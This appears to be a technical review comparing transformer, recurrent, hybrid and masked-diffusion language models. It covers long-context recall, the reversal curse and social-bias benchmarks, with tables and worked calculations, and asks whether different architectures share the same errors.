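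### Recall from ordinary sentences

Recurrent models have the same trouble with ordinary sentences as with artificial phone books. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) describes 64 training runs of models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, on 1 or 2 trillion tokens from a single web collection. The runs compare Llama transformers with three recurrent designs: Mamba-2, a version of Gated DeltaNet, and gated linear attention, a simpler design that fades its old memory and adds each new token. Half of the models also have Canon layers, which add a weighted sum of the current token's representation and those of the three tokens before it.

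In one test, the prompt gives five people's birth years in plain sentences, with unrelated Wikipedia text in between, and the model must then give the first person's year. The table shows accuracy for the models with 8 billion weights.

| Tokens of unrelated text | Transformers | Recurrent models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 99.1% | at least 99.1% |
| 500 | at least 99.5% | 94.9% to 98.2% |
| 2,000 | above 97% | at most 68.2% |
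| 4,000 | 94.6% with Canon layers | at most 50.2% |

Five names and years take up very little memory, so Allen-Zhu also doubts that capacity is the problem. The recurrent models improved with size but learned this skill much more slowly than the transformers.

The difference did not show up in standard benchmark scores. In one pair of models, both with Canon layers, a recurrent Gated DeltaNet model averaged 67.9 on 13 benchmarks and a transformer averaged 67.1. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text in the context, the Gated DeltaNet model recalled the year 68.2% of the time and the transformer 98.2%.

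These figures limit how many errors the two models can share. The recurrent model was wrong 31.8% of the time and the transformer 1.8%. If they answered the same questions, the transformer repeated at most 1.8 / 31.8, or about 6%, of the recurrent model's errors, compared with 1.8% if their errors were independent. The transformer would therefore be a good check on the recurrent model. But the recurrent model might be useless as a check on the transformer, because it could have failed on every question the transformer got wrong.

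A popular retrieval test did not reveal the problem. It hides an artificial sentence about a "special magic number" in a longer text, and all the models scored at least 99.4% when the text was 500 tokens long. Allen-Zhu attributes these scores to the sentence standing out from its surroundings, so it may work much like the flag in the experiments by Yarden and colleagues.

Both architectures failed on another simple task. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, then named three more people and stated whose birth year each of them shared. The question was when one of these additional people was born. The models had to answer without writing out any steps. Most did no better than guessing (33%). The 8-billion-weight transformers reached about 50%, but they lost most of that advantage when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. Replacing one architecture with the other would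 not have provided a reliable check on this task.

### When architectural differences disappear

Earlier experiments in Allen-Zhu's series used models with 1.3 billion weights trained on only 100 billion tokens, a typical scale for academic work. After careful tuning, most architectures scored about the same on standard benchmarks. The benefit of Canon layers was generally smaller than the variation between random seeds.

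In the larger runs, Canon layers raised the transformers' benchmark average by 0.8 to 1.5 points. At each size and training length, the worst transformer with Canon layers beat the best one without them. The larger runs used more and better text, and Allen-Zhu cannot say which made the difference visible.

A small experiment that finds no effect of architecture is therefore weak evidence that there is none. This partly applies to the loss-to-loss results, because most of those models were even smaller. But those results compare models at equal loss, so a difference in learning speed alone would not overturn them.

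Some results at the larger scale support convergence. With Canon layers, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet had nearly identical loss curves throughout training. Both models received the same batches of text in the same order, and even the small rises and falls in their losses lined up. Without Canon layers, Gated DeltaNet had performed better. Allen-Zhu suggests that its more elaborate update rule had mostly been mixing information between neighboring tokens, which Canon layers do directly.

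Even these two designs sometimes differed in how well they recalled facts. With 3 billion weights and 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, gated linear attention found the right birth year 71.4% of the time and Gated DeltaNet 54.9%. At the other two sizes they were within two percentage points of each other, so the gap may be partly noise.

Transformers with different designs can also fail quite differently, at least near the limit of the text length they trained on. Among transformers with 1.3 billion weights, adding Canon layers and reducing the use of position information raised recall from 39.8% to 93.1% when the input included 4,000 tokens of unrelated text.

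### Hybrids compared with transformers

Adding a few attention layers removes most of the recurrent models' retrieval problem. Waleffe and colleagues trained a hybrid in which 4 of 56 layers used attention. It answered phone-book questions perfectly up to about 5,500 tokens and beat the matched transformer on all 12 short tests, by 2.65 points on average.

Results on longer tests were more mixed. After further training on texts of about 16,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 83.2% at tracing variables in a long text, while the transformer scored 7.3%. The transformer tended to copy the answer from the worked example in the prompt. But it was better at finding the most frequent words in a text, scoring 58.3% against the hybrid's 46.8%.

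Small choices in a test can reverse an apparent architectural advantage. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from two passages, which were surrounded by irrelevant text. The transformer scored about six points higher than the hybrid when that text came from random Wikipedia passages, but about seven points lower when it came from HotpotQA itself.

The most important recent comparison is between Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3, two models with about 7 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI. Merrill and colleagues built the hybrid by substituting Gated DeltaNet layers for the three quarters of Olmo 3's attention layers that could use only a limited span of earlier text, and trained it on about 6 trillion tokens. It matched Olmo 3's MMLU score with 49% fewer tokens and Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer. The table gives scores after both models had also trained on long texts.

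| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| Code | 30.9 | 32.4 |
| Multiple choice, science | 66.2 | 70.0 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 78.2 | 80.4 |
| General question answering | 72.5 | 72.9 |
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| RULER, 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 85.0 |

The largest difference in the table by far is 14 points at 64,000 tokens on RULER, a set of retrieval and tracking tasks in long texts. Architecture may not account for all of it. Olmo 3 used YaRN, which rescales the model's position information so that it can handle longer texts, while the released hybrid used DroPE, which removes that information. With YaRN, the hybrid scored 76.9, 6 points above Olmo 3. The other 8 points came from switching to DroPE, and Merrill and colleagues did not report Olmo 3's score with DroPE. They suspect that DroPE suits hybrids particularly well because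 recurrent layers already keep track of word order.

The two models were not trained on exactly the same data either. The hybrid used an improved mixture from a larger Olmo 3 model and a different learning-rate schedule. An early trial with Olmo 3's original mixture showed similar trends, so the mixture probably doesn't explain the hybrid's faster learning. But the mixture could easily account for a difference of a point or two on some of the short tests.

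Merrill and colleagues avoided these problems in smaller runs with up to about 1 billion weights, in which they changed only the architecture. They fitted each architecture's losses to

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and E is the estimated loss with unlimited amounts of both. With both exponents set to 0.22, B was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. To make the last term equally small, the transformer would need (94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8 times as many tokens.

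The fits showed no clear difference in E. The cross-entropy argument predicts this if both architectures approach the same optimum at different speeds, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm it.

The runs also give little support to the idea that hybrids learn faster because they can track swaps. Merrill and colleagues trained hybrids without the negative eigenvalues that tracking swaps depends on in theory, and these hybrids predicted text about as well as the others.

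The last stage of post-training widened some of the gaps between the 7-billion-weight models, even though both learned from the same pairs of better and worse answers. Before this stage, they were within 4 points of each other on the reasoning test BBH and on AlpacaEval, a test of chat responses. Afterwards, Olmo 3 led by 12 points on BBH, and the hybrid led by 13 on AlpacaEval. These gaps may not last, because the hybrid's scores were sensitive to the software that ran it and the developers had designed the training recipe for Olmo 3.

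### Which tokens each model predicts better

Li and Merrill compared the two Olmo models token by token. The hybrid's advantage was larger on content words than on grammatical words. Over all tokens, the hybrid gave the correct token about 3% more probability than the transformer did. On tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence, the difference was only about 0.25%.

Brackets gave a similar result. The hybrid's advantage was larger on opening brackets than on closing ones in all seven kinds of text, although the difference was statistically uncertain for books. A closing bracket depends on an opening one that attention can look up. Predicting an opening bracket requires predicting that the writer is about to start something new.

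Li and Merrill then wrote artificial prompts with 32 to 1,024 tokens between a clue and the token that depended on it. The transformer was better at closing a bracket or an HTML tag at every distance, while the hybrid was better at identifying which of two people had a given attribute. At some distances the transformer favored the wrong person more than half the time. A group of transformers with that tendency could outvote a correct hybrid.

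The main patterns in ordinary text also appeared in NVIDIA's transformer and hybrid. The hybrid's advantage fell from 0.025 nats on single repeated tokens to 0.0004 on repeated 16-token sequences. NVIDIA used different data and a different recurrent layer, so the patterns probably don't come from one company's dataset. The two NVIDIA models also differ from each other in their activation functions, position information and other details, so recurrence alone may not explain the gaps between them.

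These patterns account for very little of the disagreement on individual tokens. Li and Merrill tried to predict the gap at each token from the type of word, its frequency, whether it repeated earlier text and several other features, but explained only about 0.2% of the variation. Some of the rest may be variation between seeds, which the study did not measure.

### The missing measurement of shared errors

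None of these studies reports how correlated matched models' errors are or how often the models give the same wrong answer, and neither can be calculated from average scores. After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, NVIDIA's transformer got 49.9% of MMLU questions wrong and Mamba-2 got 51.3% wrong. The share of questions that both got wrong could be anywhere from 1.2% to 49.9%, and would be 25.6% if their errors were independent.

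The NVIDIA and Olmo models are public, so anyone could measure the overlap without training a new model. The baseline described earlier, a pair of transformers that differ only in their seed, is harder to get. Allen-Zhu's public transformers include pairs that differ only in learning rate, which could give a rough estimate. An exact baseline would require training a second copy of one of the matched models, and Allen-Zhu estimates that a single run with 8 billion weights and 1 trillion tokens costs about $100,000.

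## Experiments on the reversal curse and the training objective

Most of the language-model comparisons above changed the data or the architecture and kept next-token prediction. The reversal curse seems to depend mainly on the training objective. A model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer with A when asked about B. For example, a model may correctly name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but be unable to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The same model can usually reverse a fact stated in the prompt, so the difficulty is with facts stored in the weights.

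### The original experiments

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the problem in *The Reversal Curse* and tested it with invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", which no model could have learned in pretraining. The name always came before the description for 30 invented people and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences and asked about each person in both orders. The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion weights.

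| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is partly an effect of the scoring, because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

A model could score zero and still have learned something about the reverse direction, so Berglund and colleagues also measured the probabilities it assigned to names. Given a description, GPT-3 assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the same data, at all four model sizes tested, from 350 million to 175 billion weights. The training data also included a third group of people whose facts appeared in both orders, which could have taught the model that such statements are reversible. This didn't help, nor did a larger dataset, different training settings or a switch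 to Llama.

Another experiment tested GPT-4 on real people. GPT-4 correctly named the parents of 1,000 celebrities 79% of the time, which gave the researchers 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they then asked for the child in each pair, GPT-4 succeeded for only 33% of them, even with ten attempts per question. This is weaker evidence, because outsiders don't know in which order these facts appeared in GPT-4's training text. OpenAI may also have trained the model to avoid revealing information about private individuals. But the original Llama models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

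### The gap in newer models

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the missing name or date. GPT-5 answered 82.9% of questions about facts it had stored when they were asked in the original order, and 74% in the reverse order. When it could reason before answering, the gap shrank from about 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reverse-order questions were no harder than original-order ones for any of the 13 models.

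GPT-5's gap is much smaller than GPT-4's, but the questions differed between the two studies. A small gap also doesn't show that GPT-5 can reverse a fact it has seen in only one order. Large training sets state many facts in both orders, often within one document, and Berglund and colleagues point out that this can hide the curse. The newest models Calderon and colleagues tested were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, so their results don't cover later ones.

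Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one of them. The multiple-choice results can be explained without this conclusion. If a model is asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is one of the options, it can check whether the club fits Oasis, which takes only the link from the band to the club. Reasoning may help in a similar way, since the model can write down several bands and check each one. If so, newer models can answer such questions without having learned the link from the club to the band.

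### Why next-token training leaves the reverse link untrained

An autoregressive model processes "A is B" from left to right, so it learns to predict "is" from "A" and then "B" from "A is". It never has to predict "A" from "B", because "B" comes later. The loss on this sentence therefore doesn't reward the model for answering the reverse question.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, turned this observation into a proof for two simple models. One of them has no attention and predicts the next token from the current token alone. In its simplest case, the model is a table of numbers Θ with a row for each current token and a column for each possible next token:

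probability of B after A = exp(Θ_AB) / (sum of exp(Θ_AC) over all tokens C)

Training on A followed by B raises the number in row A, column B, and lowers the other numbers in row A. The probability of A after B depends only on row B, which this training doesn't change.

Suppose there are 1,000 tokens and every number in the table starts at 0, so each next token has a probability of 0.1%. If training raises Θ_AB to 10 and leaves the rest of row A near 0, the probability of B after A rises to about 96%, while the probability of A after B stays at 0.1%.

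Zhu, Huang and colleagues proved much the same result for the other model, a one-layer transformer. As the probability of the correct answer in the trained direction approaches 1, the probability of the correct answer in the reverse direction stays at or below that of a uniform guess. They then trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs of tokens in both orders and 60 pairs in only one order. It learned the training examples almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on the 60 pairs in the reverse order.

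The proofs rely on strong simplifying assumptions, such as treating each name as a single token. In a real network, different facts share weights, so learning that B follows A could also change what the model predicts after B. Zhu, Huang and colleagues found that such effects were weak in their transformers, but the theorem doesn't rule them out for every architecture.

The order of the names seems to cause the reversal curse, rather than a failure to understand that "father" and "son" are inverse relations. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested the two explanations by training GPT-style models from scratch on synthetic text about families. After learning "A is the father of B", a model can answer "Who is the son of A?" only if it understands the inverse relation, but the question keeps A before B. "Who is the father of B?"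 uses the original relation but starts from B. The models did well on questions that kept the order and much worse on questions that reversed it. They had the same trouble with symmetric relations such as "friend", which have no separate inverse to understand.

Stating people's jobs in both orders in the training text removed the gap in these experiments. So did training a masked diffusion model on the same synthetic data, though Zhu, Liu and colleagues treat that result as qualitative because their method for fine-tuning the model was still immature.

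### Why masked diffusion models suffer less

In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), Lv, Zhang and colleagues had already attributed the curse partly to the training objective. Masked diffusion training sometimes hides A in the sentence "A is B", so the model has to predict A from B. Next-token training on the same sentence never requires that prediction.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) argues that this explanation is missing a step. The gap comes before B in training but after B in the reverse question, "B is [hidden]". A model could learn to fill the first gap without learning to fill the second.

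Their answer is a theory of a one-layer diffusion model. When the model fills a gap, each visible token adds to the scores of the possible answers. The amount that B adds to the score of A is

attention from the gap to B × stored link from B to A

Hiding A during training strengthens the stored link between A and B. Most modern models use relative position encoding, in which the distance between two tokens affects the attention weight between them but not the information that passes from one to the other. The stored link is therefore the same whether B is to the left or the right of the gap, and only the attention weight changes.

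Suppose training has raised the stored link to 10, there are 1,000 possible answers, and nothing else affects the scores. If the gap gives B an attention weight of 0.8 in the training order, A gets a score of 8 and a probability of about 75%. If the weight is 0.5 in the reverse order, the score is 5 and the probability is about 13%, which is still over 100 times the 0.1% probability of a uniform guess.

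Jeon and colleagues proved that a training step on the stored link in one order also reduces the loss in the other order. The attention B receives after the reversal depends on the positional encoding. ALiBi adds a fixed adjustment for distance to each attention score and leaves the content-dependent part of the score unchanged. RoPE, the most common encoding in current language models, rotates the vectors that attention compares, with an angle that depends on distance. With RoPE, the scores in the two orders are still positively correlated under assumptions about how these vectors vary, which the researchers call an idealization.

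The theory was tested by training one-layer diffusion models on sequences in which a lowercase letter always came before its uppercase partner. The models differed only in their position encoding. The table shows how accurately they recovered the lowercase letter.

| Position encoding | 10 tokens, trained order | 10 tokens, reverse order | 20 tokens, reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 98.3% | 11.5% | 27.8% |
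| RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% | 55.7% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.5% |

Absolute encoding adds position information to each token before attention processes it, so the stored link can differ between the left and right sides of the gap. A one-layer autoregressive transformer trained on the same sequences scored 0% in the reverse order.

The training objective and the architecture both make a large difference. With the same objective and data, one architectural choice raised reverse accuracy from 11.5% to 99.8%. It is unclear whether this choice matters as much in models with many layers.

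The researchers also fine-tuned larger models on facts stated in only one order. The table shows the models' exact-match accuracy when tested in the reverse order on parent-child pairs and on T-REx, a set of facts about many kinds of relations.

| Model | Objective | Trained from parent to child | Trained from child to parent | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Masked diffusion | 48.3% | 43.7% | 81.5% |
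| Dream 7B | Masked diffusion | 50.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Next token | 15.9% | 6.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Next token | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Next token | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen 3.5 answered at least 99% of the questions correctly in the trained order, so it had learned the facts. The released models differ in pretraining data as well as in objective, and some may have learned a few of the parent-child pairs during pretraining. But the gap appears on all three tests, and a similar gap appears in the one-layer experiment, which involved no pretraining.

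Dream's developers converted an autoregressive model into a diffusion model. Jeon and colleagues suggest that a remaining left-to-right bias may explain Dream's low score on T-REx, but they didn't test this.

### What training has to ask for

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, investigated which part of masked training accounts for its effect on the reversal curse. They trained models on most facts in both orders and on the rest in only one order, then tested the models on the missing order. For a fact "A > B", they call A the source.

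They compared three ways of training:

- Ordinary next-token prediction.
- Masked training, in which the model fills in hidden tokens with context from both sides.
- Next-token prediction on text that begins with a masked copy, such as "[hidden] > B" followed by "A > B".

| Facts | Next-token | Masked | Next-token with a masked copy | Either masked method, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
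| Simple symbols | near 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Only the results for simple symbols come from models that the researchers trained from scratch with similar architectures. For the other two sets, the masked model was BERT-Large, with 340 million weights, and the next-token models were versions of Gemma 3 with 4 billion. These models differ in size, pretraining and architecture, so the 60.2% and 86.4% figures don't measure the effect of the objective alone.

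The last column is better evidence because it changes only which tokens are hidden during training. The models could still see the source and had to predict other hidden tokens, but they never had to predict the source. Reverse accuracy fell to 0% in every case. Context from both sides is therefore not enough, and the model must also be trained at some point to predict A from B.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also found the same result in the forward direction when they trained a masked model on "A > B" without ever hiding B. The model saw B in every example and learned to use it to predict A, but it did not learn to produce B and scored 0% when asked to complete "A >".

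The method with a masked copy also complicates the claim that the objective causes the reversal curse. It changes only the training text. The architecture is the same, and the model still predicts each token from the tokens before it. When the model predicts A in the full sentence, B has already appeared in the masked copy. So next-token prediction can train the link from B to A if the data puts B before A.

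### Two links instead of one fact

A person who learns that Alice's husband is Bob seems to learn one fact that answers questions about either of them. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for a similar shared representation in models that had passed the reversal tests. They recorded internal activity while a model predicted B from A and while it predicted A from B, and found that the two patterns were very different.

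They then checked whether the models used a consistent operation to reverse a fact. They subtracted the pattern for each reversed fact from the pattern for the original and trained a linear classifier to tell these differences from differences between two separate facts. With masked copies, the classifier couldn't distinguish a fact's own reverse from an unrelated fact. In the fully masked model, it mostly confused the reverse with other facts about the same source. The models appear to store "A, therefore B" and "B, therefore A" as separate entries, though the entries could still be connected in a nonlinear way that the classifier couldn't detect.

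This is consistent with the theory of Jeon and colleagues, in which training in one order helps in the other. In their theory, the model uses the same link from B to A whether the gap comes before or after B, but the link from A to B is a separate number. Masked training strengthens both links because it sometimes hides A and sometimes hides B.

The two studies agree less on other points. The theory suggests that hiding the source should be enough, but in the test with simple symbols, the fully masked model succeeded reliably only when training hid both the source and the target. BERT reached 86.4% on invented celebrities even though it uses absolute position encoding, which did badly in the one-layer experiment. It had been trained on many other facts in both orders, which may have helped.

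Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that the curse arises because transformers fail to bind information about a concept into one consistent representation and instead entangle it with other concepts. A model that represented Alice the same way in the question and the answer might reverse facts without special training. The separate entries found by Coda-Forno and colleagues are consistent with this view. If it is right, masked training would hide the problem by adding a second link, without giving the model a unified concept of the fact.

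The binding view and the objective view are compatible. The objective explains why ordinary models lack the link from B to A, and poor binding could explain why learning the link from A to B doesn't supply it. But the two views suggest different remedies. If binding is the underlying problem, a suitable architecture might fix the curse, and Wang and Sun propose architectural changes to do this. Replacing attention with an ordinary recurrent layer would not obviously improve binding.

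### Remedies that keep next-token prediction

The most direct remedy is to change the training text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once as written and once with the words in reverse order but chosen pieces, such as names, kept intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation. The researchers argue that adding more ordinary text won't solve the problem, because even a collection the size of the internet mentions many things only rarely.

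*RECALL* (2025) objects that training on reversed text doesn't teach a model to generalize, because the model has seen every fact in both orders. In one experiment, an 8-layer transformer learned some facts in both orders and others in only one. It scored 0 on the missing order, and the paper concludes that next-token training can't produce this kind of generalization. The objection may not matter much to a developer who only wants correct answers, since a program can reverse text without understanding it.

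Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, disproved the general conclusion. They added sentences with no new information to the training data, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". They proved that these identity statements are enough for a simplified one-layer transformer to answer reverse questions. Many settings of the weights fit the training sentences, and gradient descent tends toward one that is small by a particular measure. With identity statements in the data, that solution includes the reverse links.

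They then fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on 100 random pairs of names. With ordinary sentences it answered almost none of the reverse questions, and with the added ones it answered about 50%. The method was sensitive to details:

- Accuracy was nearly 100% when each "name" was a number that took up one token, but 10% for names of three tokens.
- It ranged from 12% to 55% depending on the strength of weight decay.
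- The plainer sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work. The model instead tended to answer that the wife of Bob is Bob.

The wording that worked may explain the result. In "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", Alice's name follows a description of her husband, whom other training sentences identify as Bob. The model is therefore trained to predict Alice from a description of Bob, even though the sentence doesn't name him. This fits the rule that the source, here Alice, has to be a prediction target.

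The method is evidence that models trained with next-token prediction can avoid the curse. But it is far from practical for pretraining, because applying it to a web crawl would require someone, or another model, to identify each relation and its inverse.

### Changing the architecture but keeping the objective

There appears to be no published test of the reversal curse on Mamba, RWKV or any other purely recurrent language model. The closest evidence comes from Qwen 3.5, which Merrill and colleagues list among the hybrids that use Gated DeltaNet layers. Jeon and colleagues found that its 4-billion-parameter version scored between 0% and 3% on reverse questions, no better than the Qwen 2.5 transformer. So a model with mostly recurrent layers can have the curse in full. But Qwen 3.5 contains some attention, and the study wasn't designed to compare architectures.

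There is some theoretical reason to expect the reversal curse in a purely recurrent model such as Mamba, which also processes "A is B" from left to right and isn't trained to predict A from B. Zhu, Huang and colleagues proved that the curse can arise in a model without attention. Their proof doesn't cover Mamba, whose shared weights could in principle carry some learning from one direction to the other. A direct test would take little compute, since Jeon and colleagues trained each of their one-layer models in under an hour on a single GPU.

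If Mamba does behave this way, pairing it with a transformer would not help with facts that their shared training text states in only one order, because both models would fail when asked for those facts in reverse. Pairing the transformer with a masked diffusion model would work better, even if the diffusion model was trained on the same text and was itself a transformer. Two architectures can share a failure because they share a training objective, and comparing only autoregressive models would not reveal this cause.

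Training models on different text could also reduce the gaps they share, because the text determines which links are missing. Suppose a collection mentions each celebrity's mother only once, and 80% of those sentences put the celebrity first. Two autoregressive models trained on that collection will both lack 80% of the links from mother to celebrity. If each model learned each fact from a different sentence, and the order in one sentence didn't predict the order in the other, both would lack only 64% of these links. Writers tend to mention the better-known person first, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

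The curse may also matter less when one model checks another's answer than when both answer on their own, because the checker is given the proposed answer. If another model claims that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise, the checker can start from Tom Cruise and recall his mother, which is the direction it learned. The multiple-choice results of Calderon and colleagues suggest that models can do this. Two models that both lack a reverse link also need not give the same wrong answer. Berglund and colleagues found that their models gave the correct name no more probability than a random one, and that result does not suggest that different models would give the same wrong name.

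## Measurements of social bias across architectures

The reversal curse arises when training text states a fact in only one order. Stereotypes are also a shared fault, but training text repeats them many times. If stereotypes come from the text, a transformer and a Mamba model trained on the same collection should both learn them, and neither would be much use for detecting them in the other.

### How a text predictor learns stereotypes

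A model that predicts text well has to reproduce how often words occur together, including words for groups of people and their supposed traits. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) uses the prompt "The nurse said that". If writers continued it with "she" nine times as often as with "he", then by the cross-entropy argument the ideal model would give "she" nine times the probability of "he", whatever its architecture. If these were the only two continuations, a model that gave them equal probability would have about 0.37 nats more loss on that word than the ideal model. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) makes the same point about models such as BERT, which learn by filling in hidden words.

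Researchers first saw shared social bias in word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts. Word2vec trains a small network to predict neighboring words, while GloVe fits the numbers to a table of how often words appear together. Both recovered similar human-like associations from large collections of text, such as a link between women's names and words about family. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2023) points out that large language models behave much like these far simpler methods.

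*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) compared the output of speech translation models with their training data, in which masculine forms were more common overall. None of the models closely followed the data's pattern for individual terms, and the paper concludes that imbalances in the data can't be the only source of gender bias. Speech contains clues to the speaker's gender, so this result may not apply to text-only models.

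### How one standard test works

CrowS-Pairs consists of 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ in only a few words. One sentence expresses a stereotype about a disadvantaged group in the United States, and the other goes against it. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) gives the example "people who live in trailers are alcoholics", which could be paired with the same sentence about people who live in mansions. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which a model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability. A score of 50% is supposed to mean no bias.

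Sampling error alone makes the CrowS-Pairs score uncertain by about 2.5 percentage points in either direction. Scores for a single kind of stereotype are less reliable because they use fewer items. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that part of StereoSet, a similar test, has 242 pairs about gender and only 78 about religion. The margins of error for these are about 6 and 11 points. Some items in both tests are also flawed. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), which introduced the test of that name, reports that people who checked samples from both tests accepted 80% of the CrowS-Pairs items and 62% of the StereoSet items.

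Word frequency can also distort the result. Suppose a model gives "are alcoholics" twice as much probability after "trailers" as after "mansions", but gives "mansions" three times the probability of "trailers" after "people who live in". The sentence about mansions is then 1.5 times as probable overall, and the pair counts as evidence against a stereotype that the model has learned. The test was designed for models that fill in hidden words, and *BLOOM* (2022) describes adapting it to autoregressive models as a challenge.

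The score also ignores how strong each preference is, since a 1% difference in probability counts as much as a hundredfold one. *Social Bias Probing* (2023) criticizes using 50% as a cutoff between biased and unbiased models. A model that chooses at random would score about 50%, and *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) warns that a model with a low bias score may not be capable.

### Different models trained on the same text

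In *From n-gram to Attention*, Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025) trained 162 small transformers and 81 n-gram models, which predict words from counts of short sequences, on Wikipedia text from three different years. For some models, they added up to 1,000 stereotyped sentences written by GPT-4o, at most 0.07% of the training data. The table gives average CrowS-Pairs scores, in percent, for models trained with none or all 1,000 of these sentences. Sparse attention is a variant of attention that can ignore some earlier words entirely.

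| Model | 2018 text | 2020 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram | 41 → 42 | 44 → 44 | 42 → 42 |
| Transformer, ordinary attention | 34 → 48 | 47 → 47 | 45 → 48 |
| Transformer, sparse attention | 43 → 52 | 50 → 50 | 48 → 52 |

The number of layers and attention heads had no significant effect on the transformers' scores, while switching from 2018 to 2020 text raised the average for ordinary attention by 13 points. Kabir and colleagues conclude that data is the dominant factor. But architecture seems to affect how strongly a model responds to the data. The stereotyped sentences raised the transformers' scores by 14 and 9 points with the 2018 text and hardly changed those of the n-gram models. With the 2020 text, these sentences made no difference on average, so the effect isn't stable.

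These results also show that the scores are hard to interpret. On this test, a score closer to 50% means less bias, but adding stereotypes moved three of the six transformer averages in the table closer to 50% and none further away.

Kabir and colleagues also report that some n-gram models' scores fell steeply when the models used longer sequences, to about 26% for sequences of six words. The drop is probably an artifact of how ties are scored. Most six-word sequences in the test never occur in Wikipedia, and the simplest correction for missing counts gives every word after an unseen sequence the same probability. Sentences of equal length then often tie, and the scoring rule counts ties as not stereotyped. A better correction, which falls back on shorter sequences and should break most ties, kept the score near 49%. The ties also lower the n-gram averages in the table.

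All the model types scored highest on stereotypes about sexual orientation and lowest on those about nationality. They may have learned this pattern from Wikipedia, but *Galactica* (2022) reports nearly the same pattern for three much larger transformers with different training data. The pattern could therefore come from the test's sentences or from something common to most English text.

None of these models is a modern recurrent network. Comparing the Pythia transformers with the recurrent models RWKV-4 and Mamba could fill the gap, because their developers trained all of them on the Pile. According to Gu and Dao's original Mamba paper, the three also shared a tokenizer and trained on 300 billion tokens each, though RWKV saw shorter passages. No published study appears to compare bias scores across all three. *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024)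 compared only how well they learned tasks from examples in the prompt, and found that Mamba performed about as well as Pythia and better than RWKV.

The bias test would take little computation, since it uses only about 3,000 short sentences per model. But a difference between one Pythia model and one Mamba model would be weak evidence that architecture matters, because Pythia models differ a lot among themselves. On one set of sentences in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024), the Pythia model with 410 million weights got a gender-fairness score of 28.7, while its counterpart trained on the Pile with duplicate documents removed got 11.9. The Pythia runs that Fehlauer and colleagues compared could serve as a baseline, since they differ only in their random seed. Comparing the models' preferences pair by pair would also be better than comparing total scores,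 because models with the same total can prefer different sentences, just as equally accurate models can make different errors.

### Gendered words in biographies

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, trained Mamba models to identify a person's medical occupation from a short biography. They traced each prediction back through the network to find the five tokens that contributed most, then counted how many were gendered words. They compared the results with an earlier study's figures for three transformers.

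| Model | Share of gendered words, surgeons | Share of gendered words, nurses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14% | 24% |
| T5 | 10% | 11% |
| RoBERTa | 1% | 6% |
| Mamba, 130 million weights | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| Mamba, 1.4 billion weights | 0.1% | 4.2% |

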